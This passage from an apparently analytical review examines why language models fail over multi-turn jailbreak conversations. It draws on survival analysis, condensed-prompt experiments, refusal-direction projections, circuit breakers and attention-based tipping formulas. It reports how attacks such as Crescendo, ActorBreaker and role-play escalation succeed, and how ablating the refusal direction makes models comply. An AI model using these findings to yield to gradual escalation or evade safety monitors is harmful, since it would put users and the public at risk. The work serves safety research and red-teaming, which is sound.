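The best evidence of a leak over many turns comes from harmless tasks. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's next-token predictions diverged from GPT-4.1's as a conversation went on. They call this divergence drift, but it differs from the drift in the diffusion model. In the tasks they tested, the divergence moved up and down around a fairly stable level instead of growing without limit.

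They described the change from one turn to the next with a straight line:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + bD(t) + noise

D is the divergence. If b is negative, a high divergence tends to fall and a low one tends to rise, and it settles at −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated settling level was 20.4, and it fell to 17.6 when the researchers inserted reminders of the user's goal.

A leak would make the slope b negative, but so would measurement noise. If the true divergence never changed and each reading had an independent random error, a lower reading would usually follow an unusually high one, and b would be close to −1. The leveling off and the effect of reminders are therefore better evidence of a leak than the slope is. Neither shows that a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests fades in the same way.

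*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that a model's departure from its intended behavior can slow down but can't reverse while the conversation continues. A correction doesn't delete the text it corrects, so the earlier content can still influence later replies.

Earlier turns stay in the context as long as the whole conversation fits in the context window, but they can still lose influence. In the many-shot experiment by Chen and colleagues, adding one refusal at the start of the prompt did little, but adding it at the end stopped most attacks, even though the full text was in the context both times. Because the experiment used a single prompt, it shows that position within a text matters, but not how quickly a turn loses influence in a real conversation.

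### Conversations condensed into one prompt

If an attack depends on the model's resistance weakening gradually, it should be much less effective when all the user's messages arrive at once. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One-Shot is Enough*, using 537 conversations in which people had jailbroken a model. They combined the user's messages from each conversation into a single prompt, in the original order and without the model's replies, using three different formats.

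| Model | Original conversation | Single prompt, range over three formats | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |

The paper's headline gains come from the last column, where the condensed version gets three attempts and the original gets one. The range is a fairer comparison. There, the condensed version did better on Mistral 7B, did 4 to 8 points worse on Llama-3-70B, and had mixed results on the other two models. Condensing also reduced severity somewhat. On GPT-4o mini, the original conversations got the maximum harmfulness score in 31.7% of cases, compared with 15.6% to 22.9% for the single prompts.

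Many of these attacks therefore don't need separate turns, which makes sense because the text is the model's only record of the conversation. The result suggests that the content of the text measures "time" in the diffusion model better than the number of turns does. It also shows that a model can comply without having made concessions in earlier replies.

Accumulation could still happen within the single reply, because the prompt asks the model to answer the messages in sequence, and each answer becomes context for the next. Ha and colleagues also kept the messages in their original order, so the results don't show that order is irrelevant. Testing that would require shuffling the messages within the condensed prompt. Some tactics lost their effect without real turns, particularly those that build on a refusal the model has just given. People had also already used live conversations to find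 the sequences that worked, so an attacker may need time to find a sequence even if it then works in a single prompt.

*MultiBreak* (2026) found that messages that look harmless alone can become effective attacks within a dialogue, which seems to suggest that the turns are necessary. In the five categories of harm where single prompts worked least well, six-turn dialogues raised the success rate by up to 44.8 points. But a program wrote those single prompts separately for the same kinds of request, so they did not contain the dialogues' messages. The comparison shows that the dialogues were better attacks, but the condensed conversations are a better test of whether the turns were necessary.

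### Compliance as learning

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling the Irrational Agent*, fitted a psychological model directly to sequences of refusals and compliance. It is a model of learning from reward, not a diffusion model, but it includes forms of leak and state dependence. The experiment adapts the Iowa gambling task, in which people learn from wins and losses which decks of cards to choose. On each of 50 turns, a language model chose whether to refuse or comply, then received feedback.

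In the fitted model, each option has a value Q, which changes after a reward r:

Q(new) = Q(old) + α(r − Q(old))

The weight α was 0.74 when the outcome was better than expected and only 0.18 when it was worse, so the order of outcomes matters. Starting from zero, a reward of +1 followed by −1 leaves a value of 0.43, while −1 followed by +1 leaves 0.69. The rule also gives recent outcomes more weight, much as a leak does. After one good outcome, 26% of the previous value remains, and after two in a row, 7% remains.

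The fitted model then adds a constant preference for complying and a bonus for repeating the last choice, which the researchers call choice inertia. The bonus is a simple kind of state dependence, since a language model that has just complied is more likely to comply again. The total determines the probability of complying, so the readout is graded and has no bound. That suits Gemini, which failed and then recovered, while DeepSeek-R1 tended to stay compliant once it had failed.

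The content of the turns also mattered far more than their number. In the baseline, with neutral wording and ordinary rewards, the average vulnerability score was 0.00 even though the task ran for 50 turns. It rose to 0.28 when the rewards were larger and to 0.76 when the feedback emphasized what the model had missed by refusing.

The evidence for the individual parts of the fitted model is weaker. The version with unequal weights, a constant preference, inertia and altered perception of rewards fitted best of 22 versions, but it was also the most flexible, and neither measure of fit penalized extra parameters. The researchers note that a forced choice between refusing and complying simplifies open-ended dialogue. In an ordinary conversation, a language model can give a partial answer and earns no points for complying, so the weights of 0.74 and 0.18 may not apply.

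## When conversations fail: turns to failure and the rival of repeated chances

A language model that gives its first unsafe reply at turn eight may have been accumulating evidence since turn one, or it may have had the same small chance of failing at every turn and got through the first seven by luck. Both explanations can fit the same attack success rate, but they predict failures at different times.

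### Hazard, survival and censoring

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a death or a machine failure. Here the event is the first unsafe reply. The hazard, h(t), is the probability of failing at turn t if no failure has happened before it. The survival curve, S(t), is the share of conversations that have not failed by the end of turn t. Each turn multiplies that share by the chance of getting through it:

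S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Some conversations end without a failure because the test reaches its turn limit or the user leaves. Statisticians call these conversations censored. A standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, counts each conversation only at the turns it reached. Suppose 100 conversations begin, 10 fail at turn 1, and 9 of the remaining 90 fail at turn 2. Then 21 users leave, and 6 of the last 60 conversations fail at turn 3. The hazard, or the share of remaining conversations that fail, is 10% at every turn, so the estimated chance of getting through all three turns without a failure is 0.9³, or 73%. Counting the 21 conversations that users left as safe would give 75%, and leaving them out would give 68%.

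*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses this method on models that read images as well as text. A dialogue fails at the first turn whose safety score drops below 2, on a scale from −3 to 3, and is censored if it gets through ten turns. The original models' survival curves fell quickly, often below 50%, while the same models survived longer after extra multi-turn safety training, which shows that the training prevents or delays failures. But every survival curve falls, so a falling curve alone is not evidence of accumulation. Accumulation and repeated chances differ in the hazard, which is the probability that a dialogue fails at a given turn if it has not failed before.

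### The hazard each account predicts

If every turn carries the same independent chance of failure, the hazard is flat. At 10% per turn, 57% of conversations fail by turn 8, even though a conversation that reaches turn 8 is no more likely to fail on that turn than it was on turn 1.

A diffusion to one bound starts with almost no hazard, because the total needs time to reach the bound. The hazard then rises and eventually settles. The settling level follows from the exponent in the inverse Gaussian formula, which expands to:

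−(b − vt)²/(2s²t) = −b²/(2s²t) + vb/s² − v²t/(2s²)

In a long conversation, the first term on the right shrinks toward zero and the second is constant. Only the third keeps growing with t, so the share of surviving conversations falls roughly as exp(−v²t/(2s²)), and the hazard approaches v²/(2s²).

That limit does not depend on the distance b, so starting a model farther from the bound delays the dangerous turns without reducing the final hazard. A lower drift delays them and also reduces the final hazard. With s = 1, the final hazard is about 12% per turn for a drift of 1/2 and about 5% for a drift of 1/3.

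Under a graded readout, the hazard is the probability of complying at each turn. If the log-odds keep rising, the hazard rises too, until failure is nearly certain. The next table compares these predictions, using the earlier examples of a diffusion (b = 6, v = 0.5) and a graded readout (log-odds that start at −6 and rise by 0.5 per turn). In the last column, half of the conversations have a constant hazard of 30% and the other half a constant hazard of 2%.

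| Turn | Independent chances | Diffusion to one bound | Graded readout | Mix of easy and hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0.4% | 16% |
| 4 | 10% | 3% | 2% | 9% |
| 8 | 10% | 11% | 12% | 4% |
| 12 | 10% | 13% | 50% | 3% |
| 20 | 10% | 14% | 98% | 2% |

The diffusion model's hazard peaks near 14% at about turn 20, then falls toward 12%. The first three columns are almost the same at turn 8. A test needs early turns to distinguish independent chances from accumulation, and late turns to distinguish a bound from a graded readout. Even late turns may not be enough, because if the log-odds leak, they would level off, and the hazard would level off too.

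### Why pooling hides the pattern

In the last column of the table, the hazard falls from 16% to 2% although each conversation's hazard is constant. The easy conversations fail early, so mostly hard ones remain in the later turns. This can also happen if every conversation follows a diffusion but some requests have a much higher drift than others. If a diffusion has negative drift, its hazard also rises and then falls toward zero, because most of its conversations never fail.

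A falling hazard therefore rules out very little. A rising hazard is more informative because no mix of constant hazards can produce it, but the attacker's schedule can also make the hazard rise. If the attacker asks for nothing harmful until turn six, the first five turns are safe whether or not the model accumulates evidence.

Researchers can reduce the pooling problem by testing each request many times and comparing results within the same request. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Helpful to a Fault* for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They gave each of 44 harmful tasks its own baseline hazard and estimated the effect of the attack's language within each task, so that a language would not look dangerous merely because its easy tasks failed first. Their method can show whether a language raises the risk, but because it lets the baseline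 hazards take any shape, it does not test whether the risk builds up.

### Wrong answers under pressure

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied survival analysis to 36,951 conversational turns from nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Each conversation began with an academic question that the model answered correctly. Up to eight follow-up messages then pressed the model to change its answer by expressing doubt, claiming expertise, being rude or suggesting a wrong answer. The study counted the first wrong answer, rather than a harmful reply, as the failure. It treated conversations with no wrong answer as censored after the eighth follow-up.

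A model that gives up a correct answer under pressure resembles one that gives up a refusal, but safety training targets only the second behavior. The results are therefore more useful as a guide to research methods than as evidence about jailbreaks.

Li and colleagues compared several statistical models of the time to failure. In one family, the accelerated failure time models, a risk factor stretches or shrinks that time. They tried a Weibull version, whose hazard can only rise, only fall or stay flat, and a log-normal version, whose hazard rises and then falls, much like a diffusion's. Both had a prediction error of 0.180, so eight turns were evidently too few to tell the two shapes apart. The comparison did not include the inverse Gaussian, so it does not directly test the diffusion model.

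Those errors may also be too low. At the eighth turn, the log-normal version had an error of 0.000, although 52 of the 140 test conversations never failed. Real forecasts are almost never that accurate. The whole-conversation summaries that the models used may have revealed how the conversations ended, or the scoring may have left out the conversations that reached the limit.

### Whether semantic drift protects

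Li and colleagues also measured semantic drift, using a program that turns each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The drift between two consecutive user messages is one minus the cosine similarity of their lists, so it is zero for identical messages and larger for unrelated ones. Cumulative semantic drift is the sum of these values.

Abrupt shifts raised the hazard sharply, with an estimated hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o, where 1 would mean no effect. However, the question stayed the same throughout each conversation, and the follow-ups all came from eight templates, so a large shift may mark a change in the kind of pressure more than a change of topic. If the most persuasive templates also have the most distinctive wording, they would produce both the large shifts and the failures.

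Cumulative semantic drift appeared to have the opposite effect. In the accelerated failure time models, it was associated with survival times 1.4 to 2.6 times as long. Li and colleagues conclude that models adapt to gradual changes in a conversation, and that the effect is not a statistical artifact.

Cumulative semantic drift can look protective simply because conversations that survive longer accumulate more of it. Suppose a conversation has a 10% chance of failing at each turn it reaches, and each turn after the first adds 0.3 to the drift, which has no effect on failure. A conversation that fails at turn 2 has a total drift of 0.3, while one that lasts to turn 8 has a total of 2.1. A model given only these totals would find that drift protects against failure. The accelerated failure time results have this problem if the summaries stop when a conversation fails.

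Li and colleagues found the same protective pattern with Cox regression, which avoids that error by comparing conversations at the same turn. The result can still be biased, because only conversations that have not yet failed remain in the comparison. An answer that has survived several large shifts was probably robust to begin with. Among conversations that reach turn six, those with the most past semantic drift may therefore contain the most robust answers, even if no model adapted.

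However, the paper also links greater cumulative semantic drift to earlier failure. Its high-risk group, described as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift, has a median survival of 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 in the low-risk group. Longer survival cannot explain this, since longer conversations accumulate more drift and would fall in the high-drift group. The medians differ slightly between the statistical models, which suggests that the groups may instead reflect each model's overall risk estimate. Either way, the evidence that cumulative drift protects against failure is weak.

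### An early warning

The same work includes a warning monitor that estimates, at each turn, the probability of a failure within the next two turns, 1 − S(t+2)/S(t), and raises an alert if it exceeds a threshold. Among the 140 test conversations, the monitor flagged 76% of the 88 that later failed and 19% of the 52 that did not. The median warning came two turns before the failure. A simpler rule based only on semantic drift flagged 62% of the conversations that failed and 32% of those that did not.

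The monitor therefore detected something about the conversations that failed, but it could have done so by recognizing hard questions or fragile models from the start, without any total building up inside the language model. Li and colleagues ran the monitor on finished conversations. If its inputs included summaries of later turns, it would do worse in a live chat.

### Flat hazards, early spikes and two peaks

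The hazard can change over the course of the same task in different ways for different models. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. At each of up to 20 steps, an agent chose whether to keep waiting or take the smaller reward, which ended the run. Agents took the smaller reward in about one in six of the 84,540 runs, which covered eight models.

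In the marshmallow task, no attacker adapts to the agent, and little changes from one step to the next except the step number and, in some runs, information about what other agents did. This is an advantage over most jailbreak experiments, although taking a marshmallow is not unsafe.

Bogdanov and colleagues found three main patterns. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, as expected from independent chances. Some models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, tended to fail early. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had two peaks, one early and one late. A single diffusion to a fixed bound cannot produce two peaks, because its hazard rises only once. Two peaks require either a mix of different runs or a process that changes partway through.

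In the pooled data, 6.2% of agents took the reward at the first step. The overall failure rate implies that the hazard then averaged about 0.7% per step. This looks like the mix of easy and hard cases in the table above, which the experiment did contain. Compared with telling the agent to play an adult, telling it to play a child multiplied the odds of taking the reward at a given step by 8.65, and telling it to play a senior multiplied them by 5.60. The pooled curve therefore doesn't describe any one model in any one role.

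The agents' stated reasons also changed. Craving fell from 43% of the reasons in the first six steps to 16% in the last six, when fatigue rose to 20% and weighing costs and benefits was the most common reason. Bogdanov and colleagues don't take this as evidence that models get tired. The models may be repeating what people say in such situations, and an agent at the first step hasn't yet had a long wait to give as a reason.

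Unsafe replies can also come very early. *ADVERSA* (2026) recorded four jailbreaks in 15 conversations, three in the first round and one in the second. The hazard was 20% in the first round, 8% in the second and zero afterward. This pattern would be surprising if most conversations started far below a bound, but four failures are too few to show how the hazard changes over rounds.

### Many turns or many attempts

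The main alternative to the accumulation explanation is that a long conversation just gives the attacker more chances. On this view, if an attack counts as successful when any of its N turns produces an unsafe reply, it should be compared with N single attempts rather than one. For example, if a single prompt succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of ten independent prompts would succeed 65% of the time. A ten-turn attack with a 60% success rate would look six times as effective as a single prompt, but it would be less effective than ten separate prompts.

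Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, scored the same attacks in both ways, by whether the last reply was unsafe and by whether any of the first ten replies was. The difference is clearest for GOAT, an automated attack that always uses all ten turns. The middle column below is the calculated chance that at least one reply would be unsafe if all ten turns were independent and as risky as the final one.

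| Model | Last reply unsafe | Any of ten, if turns were independent | Any of ten, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.7% | 98% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 25.2% | 95% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 17.6% | 86% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.5% | 54% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 40% | 66.7% |

Counting a success at any turn, rather than only at the last, multiplies the success rate by 2 to 13, so much of the difference between published figures could come from this choice. But the numbers do not fit well with the assumption that every turn has the same independent chance of success. That assumption predicts too many successes for the first four models, probably because some requests are much harder than others and keep failing. It predicts too few for Llama, which means that earlier turns were on average riskier than the last.

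The table is also hard to reconcile with an absorbing bound, because about 62% of the Llama conversations contained an unsafe reply but ended with a safe one. Some of these may not be real recoveries, since the attacker's later messages can move away from the original request and give the model something harmless to answer.

Extra chances explain much more of the success of some attacks than of others. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five attacks with up to 50 exchanges and then with at most ten, no restarts and limited retries. These are the results for three of them:

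| Attack | Target | Up to 50 exchanges | At most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorBreaker | GPT-4o | 64.8% | 30.8% |
| X-Teaming | GPT-5 | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| Crescendo | GPT-5 | 24.1% | 24.8% |

ActorBreaker and X-Teaming can start again with a new approach when one fails, so their success rates drop a lot when they can't. Crescendo escalates gradually, and its success rate did not drop. Its success must depend on more than the number of exchanges, although ten exchanges are still enough for both accumulation and luck to contribute.

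When Zhang and colleagues repeated whole attacks, success kept rising with the number of runs. With enough runs, random variation within one fixed strategy worked about as well as a prepared list of different strategies. Repeated chances therefore matter between conversations, whatever happens within them.

Restarting an attack also has diminishing returns. Talokar and colleagues allowed each attack up to ten plans, each with up to ten turns. For the agent Qwen3-Next, the average score for completing the harmful tasks was 35.1 out of 100 with a single prompt, 67.8 with up to five plans and 72.7 with up to ten. The last five plans added 4.9 points, presumably because attacks on the easier tasks had already succeeded.

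To capture such differences, Talokar and colleagues add up the share of tasks broken within one plan, within two plans, and so on. With a limit of ten plans, a task broken on the first contributes ten, a task broken on the tenth contributes one, and a task that is never broken contributes nothing, so two agents with the same final success rate can get very different scores.

*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found that whether several turns worked better than several separate prompts depended on the task and the model, although later turns always revealed failures that single-turn tests had missed. Later turns could reveal these failures because evidence builds up over a conversation, or because the conversation reaches questions that were not in any of the single prompts.

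Repeating a request within one conversation raises the chance of success much less than making independent attempts. In the ordering experiments by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, up to ten rewordings barely raised Llama-3's success rate above the 34% of a single request, whereas ten independent attempts at that rate would have raised it to 98%. Large differences in difficulty between the requests could explain part of that gap, and the refusals accumulating in the context could explain the rest.

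*Reject, Remember, Retry* answers the repeated-chances argument, which it attributes to Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025). It compares versions of one attack that had the same number of retries but kept different information about earlier failures. Their success rates within five runs ranged from 36% to 51%, so the number of chances cannot fully explain the results. But the difference came from what the attacker learned, which need not change anything inside the target model.

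The paper's running risk score was weakly linked to later success, and the link came mainly from the bottom of the scale. On one set of requests, later success was two to five times as likely once the score rose above the lowest fifth, but further increases made little difference.

### Attackers who adapt or stop early

Like drift, the hazard depends on the attacker as well as the model. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini with medical conversations of four turns. These are the shares of unsafe replies with a fixed script and with an attacker that responded to the model:

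| Attacker | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | 34.5% | | | 58.6% |
| Adaptive | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |

Both attackers began at the same level, so the later gap comes from what they did next. A version that adapted its wording but not its tactics reached 59.7% at turn 4, so the choice of tactic added 19.1 points.

The adaptive attacker's curve does not look like slow accumulation. At least 66% of the conversations that were safe at turn 1 must have turned unsafe at turn 2, and the share of unsafe replies hardly changed afterward. The model may have crossed a nearby bound, or the attacker may have found its best tactic on the second try. The curve plots shares of unsafe replies rather than hazards, so it doesn't show how many conversations first failed at turn 3 or 4.

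Stopping at the first success creates another distortion. In Feng and colleagues' study, for one set of requests, successful attacks took a median of two turns, while failed ones averaged 7.6 and mostly ran to the ten-turn limit. Only the hard cases produce long conversations, so looking at those alone would make length seem to protect the model. The average length also rose from 2.7 turns against the weakest model to 6.3 against the strongest, because more attempts continued without success.

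Giving up early has the opposite effect. The Kaplan–Meier estimator assumes the conversations that stop would have faced the same risk as those that continue. Suppose 50 conversations have a hazard of 20% per turn and another 50 have none. After ten failures at turn 1, the true pooled hazard at turn 2 is 8 in 90, or 9%. If the attacker has already abandoned the 50 conversations with no hazard, the estimate is 8 in 40, or 20%. The estimated hazard no longer falls, and the data look like independent chances.

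Turn counts can also leave out attempts. Some attacks delete a refused exchange from the history and try again. Feng and colleagues note that the reported length of one such attack counts only the turns that remain. A conversation recorded as failing at turn three may have taken ten tries, which makes the hazard per recorded turn look too high.

Finally, an attack that stops when an automated judge reports success also stops when the judge reports success by mistake. If a judge wrongly labels 2% of safe replies as unsafe, and its errors are independent, it will report a success in 18% of ten-turn conversations with a model that never fails. These false failures are equally likely at every turn, which is the flat hazard that the repeated-chances account predicts. Feng and colleagues warn that such errors inflate success rates, especially when the same judge stops the attack and scores the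 final result.

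## What changes inside the model as a conversation goes on

Failure times show when a model first gave an unsafe reply, but not what changed inside it beforehand. With an open-weight model, researchers can record the activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text) and check whether some quantity in them moves closer, from turn to turn, to the level at which the model complies.

To count as accumulated evidence, a quantity inside the model would have to still reflect earlier messages when the latest message is the same. Changing it artificially should change the reply. If there is a fixed bound, the model should also become unsafe at about the same level of the quantity, whatever messages led up to it.

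### The refusal direction

The best-known candidate comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations that followed 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first:

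r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Arditi and colleagues calculated this vector at every layer of the model and at several token positions, then kept the version that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions.

The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from the activations, the models complied much more often. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore helps cause refusals.

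To follow it through a conversation, a researcher takes the activations x at the end of each user message and calculates their projection onto the direction:

p = r̂ · x

Here r̂ is the vector r scaled to a length of one, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A high p is associated with refusal. In the diffusion model, the drop in p would be the accumulated evidence for complying.

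Later work found that more than one direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Their cosine similarity was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Projection onto a single direction may therefore reasonably measure how strongly a model tends to refuse, but it can miss changes along other directions.

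### A harm signal that fails or one that is outweighed

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines models' internal representations during Crescendo, the gradually escalating attack. The paper uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version fine-tuned with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful text.

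The team carried out five successful attacks by hand. For each one, they kept the final unsafe reply the same and varied how many of the preceding exchanges the model received. Probes, small classifiers that read activations, then labeled each token of the reply as harmful or harmless. The probes had learned this distinction from single-turn exchanges, where they were more than 99% accurate.

The probes labeled fewer tokens in the unsafe reply as harmful when more of the conversation history preceded it. The share usually dropped sharply when the researchers added a single earlier exchange. With the full history, the model's representation of the reply was closer to that of harmless text than to that of harmful text. When a direct harmful request replaced the history, the share rose again, even though the reply was identical.

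This is a problem for the simplest form of the accumulation hypothesis, in which the model detects the harm but the reasons for complying gradually outweigh it. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest instead that each message lacks obvious signs of harm, so the model complies as it would with any ordinary request. In that case, perceived harm never builds up, and the reasons for complying may have nothing to outweigh. A stricter refusal threshold would then help little, because the model would hardly register the request as harmful. It would need to recognize the harm in the conversation as a whole.

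Test results for circuit breakers support this explanation. In earlier tests, they cut the success rate of various single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%, but automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time against the defended model, compared with 64.2% against the original. Circuit breakers respond to internal representations of harm, so they should fail this way if those representations are missing.

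However, the same measurements could reflect accumulating evidence that the conversation is innocent. Other jailbreaks seem to leave the harm signal in place. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. Some attacks may therefore stop the model from recognizing harm, while others stop it from refusing even though it recognizes the harm. Tracking both directions through the same conversations would help to distinguish these cases.

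The probes were trained on single-turn text, so they may be detecting some other feature of long conversations, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. They are also applied to the tokens of the reply, so they measure the model after it has started to process unsafe text, not when it would decide whether to refuse. And the last message of a Crescendo attack often refers to something earlier, so it makes little sense alone. That could explain part of the sharp drop when the first earlier exchange is added back.

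A harmless history doesn't always weaken the signal much. *ALTSTEER* (2026) placed a harmless question on the same subject, and the model's answer, before an openly harmful request. A detector based on the refusal signal flagged 93.0% of the requests when they appeared alone and 89.5% when they followed the harmless exchange. One exchange is very little history, but the result suggests that both the mild wording of Crescendo's final message and the conversation before it matter.

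### Most of the change comes at the first turn

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, tracked the refusal projection itself. Their attack combines a professional role with softened wording and adapts over up to seven turns. It obtained a fully unsafe reply to between 74.0% and 96.1% of requests from five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The internal measurements come only from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These are the projections in its final layer:

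| Point in the conversation | Projection onto the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Original request, asked directly | 2.35 |
| After turn 1 | 0.13 |
| After turn 2 | 0.08 |
| After turn 3 | −0.01 |

The projection falls at every step, but about 94% of the fall comes at the first turn, so the movement away from refusal is less steady than Li and colleagues describe. The first turn also introduces the role and the softer wording, so the comparison is between two different requests and doesn't measure what extra turns contribute. In the diffusion model's terms, the attack starts the conversation close to the bound, and the drift that follows is small.

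The refusal projection is also a poor running total on its own. Harmless technical discussions and creative writing have low projections too, as Li and colleagues point out, so a low value doesn't mean that a model is about to fail. A model can also fail without a low projection. Two other attacks, X-Teaming and ActorAttack, succeeded on 85.5% and 79.0% of requests to the same model, although they left the projection clearly positive. If there is a fixed bound, it therefore isn't a fixed level of this projection.

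Li and colleagues report abrupt transitions alongside the gradual movement. They estimated how much information the activations at each token carry about whether the model will eventually comply. The estimate peaked sharply at particular tokens, especially the names of characters in the assigned role. These jumps occur within a prompt, so the change between turns could still be gradual or sudden. The team also used t-SNE to map the activations in two dimensions. The map shows one large move into the region of compliance followed by small steps, but t-SNE distorts distances, so the step lengths are not reliable.

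Earlier turns had some effect. Without any history, the attack's success rate on a second set of requests fell 25.5 points, from 94% to a still high rate of about 70%. When the researchers kept the final query the same, inserting a refusal into the history reduced compliance, most of all when the refusal came late or replaced the opening. But compliance was higher with only the last earlier exchange than with the last two, the opposite of what we would expect if every exchange simply added evidence for complying.

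Li and colleagues also interpret their results in Bayesian terms, but they do not fit this account to the projections.

### Whether a direction keeps its meaning

A projection is useful over many turns only if the direction keeps the same meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that the meaning can change. Working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, they identified a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions.

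Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. Within three turns, the factual and non-factual answers had switched sides along the factuality direction. The same happened along an ethics direction. They then fitted a new factuality direction that stayed correct on opposite day and tested it in two role-play conversations, one about the model's consciousness and one in which the model comes to describe itself as a god. Answers to questions about the topic of the conversation still switched sides, while answers about basic science stayed roughly where they were.

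These flips also occurred when Gemma received a conversation written by another model. A science fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt clearly presented it as a story. In a scripted debate about consciousness, the representation swung back and forth, which looks more like the model following its current role than accumulating evidence.

Lampinen and colleagues did not test the refusal direction, but it could have the same problem. A falling projection onto it might mean that the model is less inclined to refuse, or that it now represents refusal along a different direction. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along one direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A researcher who erases or adds the refusal direction at turn one would therefore need to repeat the test at later turns.

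### A formula for the tipping point

Physicists have tried to derive the moment of failure from the model's structure. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, start with a single attention head. They represent the items in the conversation so far (P₁, P₂ and so on), desirable content (B) and undesirable content (D) as vectors. The head forms a weighted average, c, of the text. The next piece of output is desirable if c · B is larger than c · D, and undesirable otherwise.

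After n pieces of desirable output, the margin between the two is proportional to:

Σ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) exp(Pᵢ·B/T) − n (B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/T)

T is a scaling constant. The sum on the left is the lead that the conversation so far gives to desirable content. The term on the right reduces that lead with every piece of output, provided that B·D is larger than B·B. This can happen if D is a longer vector that points in a similar direction, and it means that desirable output gradually undermines itself. Setting the margin to zero gives the tipping point:

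n* = Σ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) exp(Pᵢ·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/T)]

Rounding the result up gives the number of desirable pieces before the output changes. In a two-dimensional example from the paper, with T = 1, the tipping point is 1 after adding two items that lean toward D and 4 after adding two that lean away from it.

This has the same form as b/v, the mean time to failure in the diffusion model, because both divide a starting distance by the amount lost per step. The formula therefore contains an accumulator without noise, but only the sign of the margin behaves like a sum. The margin's size depends on the average c, which approaches B in a long output, so the margin levels off. The steps are pieces of output within a reply, although earlier turns can enter through the P vectors.

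Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six models with 124 million to 410 million parameters, such as GPT-2, none of which had safety training. They asked each model three loaded questions, including whether the Earth is flat. In 16 of the 18 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether undesirable output would come immediately or after a delay. Always predicting "immediately" would have been right in 13 cases, or 72%. A rule with that accuracy would get at least 16 right by luck about 9% of the time, so the formula's advantage is uncertain. The models were also far smaller than commercial chatbots, and Johnson and Huo accept that safety training could prevent tipping on some topics.

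### The successor, and a test on real chats

The May revision of Johnson and Huo's *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) centers on the quantity x = C · (D − B), where C is the average of the activations over the conversation so far. A positive x predicts that undesirable output will begin immediately. The formula predicted the right kind of timing in 19 of 21 cases across seven models, which now include Pythia-12B. The paper's significance test compares this result with a coin toss, which is too easy a standard if most shifts are immediate, as they were in the February version.

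In Pythia-12B, x grew by a factor of up to 405 from the first layers to the last on loaded questions, but only 25 on a question about the capital of France. This growth happens while the model processes a single text, so it isn't evidence of accumulation from turn to turn. The direction D − B partly overlapped with a refusal direction on the loaded questions (cosine similarity of 0.38 to 0.65), but hardly at all on the question about France (0.04).

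The most relevant test used 207,443 chatbot messages from the chat logs that Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied. Johnson and Huo estimated how three features of the conversation were associated with an undesirable next reply. An odds ratio of 1 means no association:

| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was undesirable | 4.73 | 3.48–6.42 |
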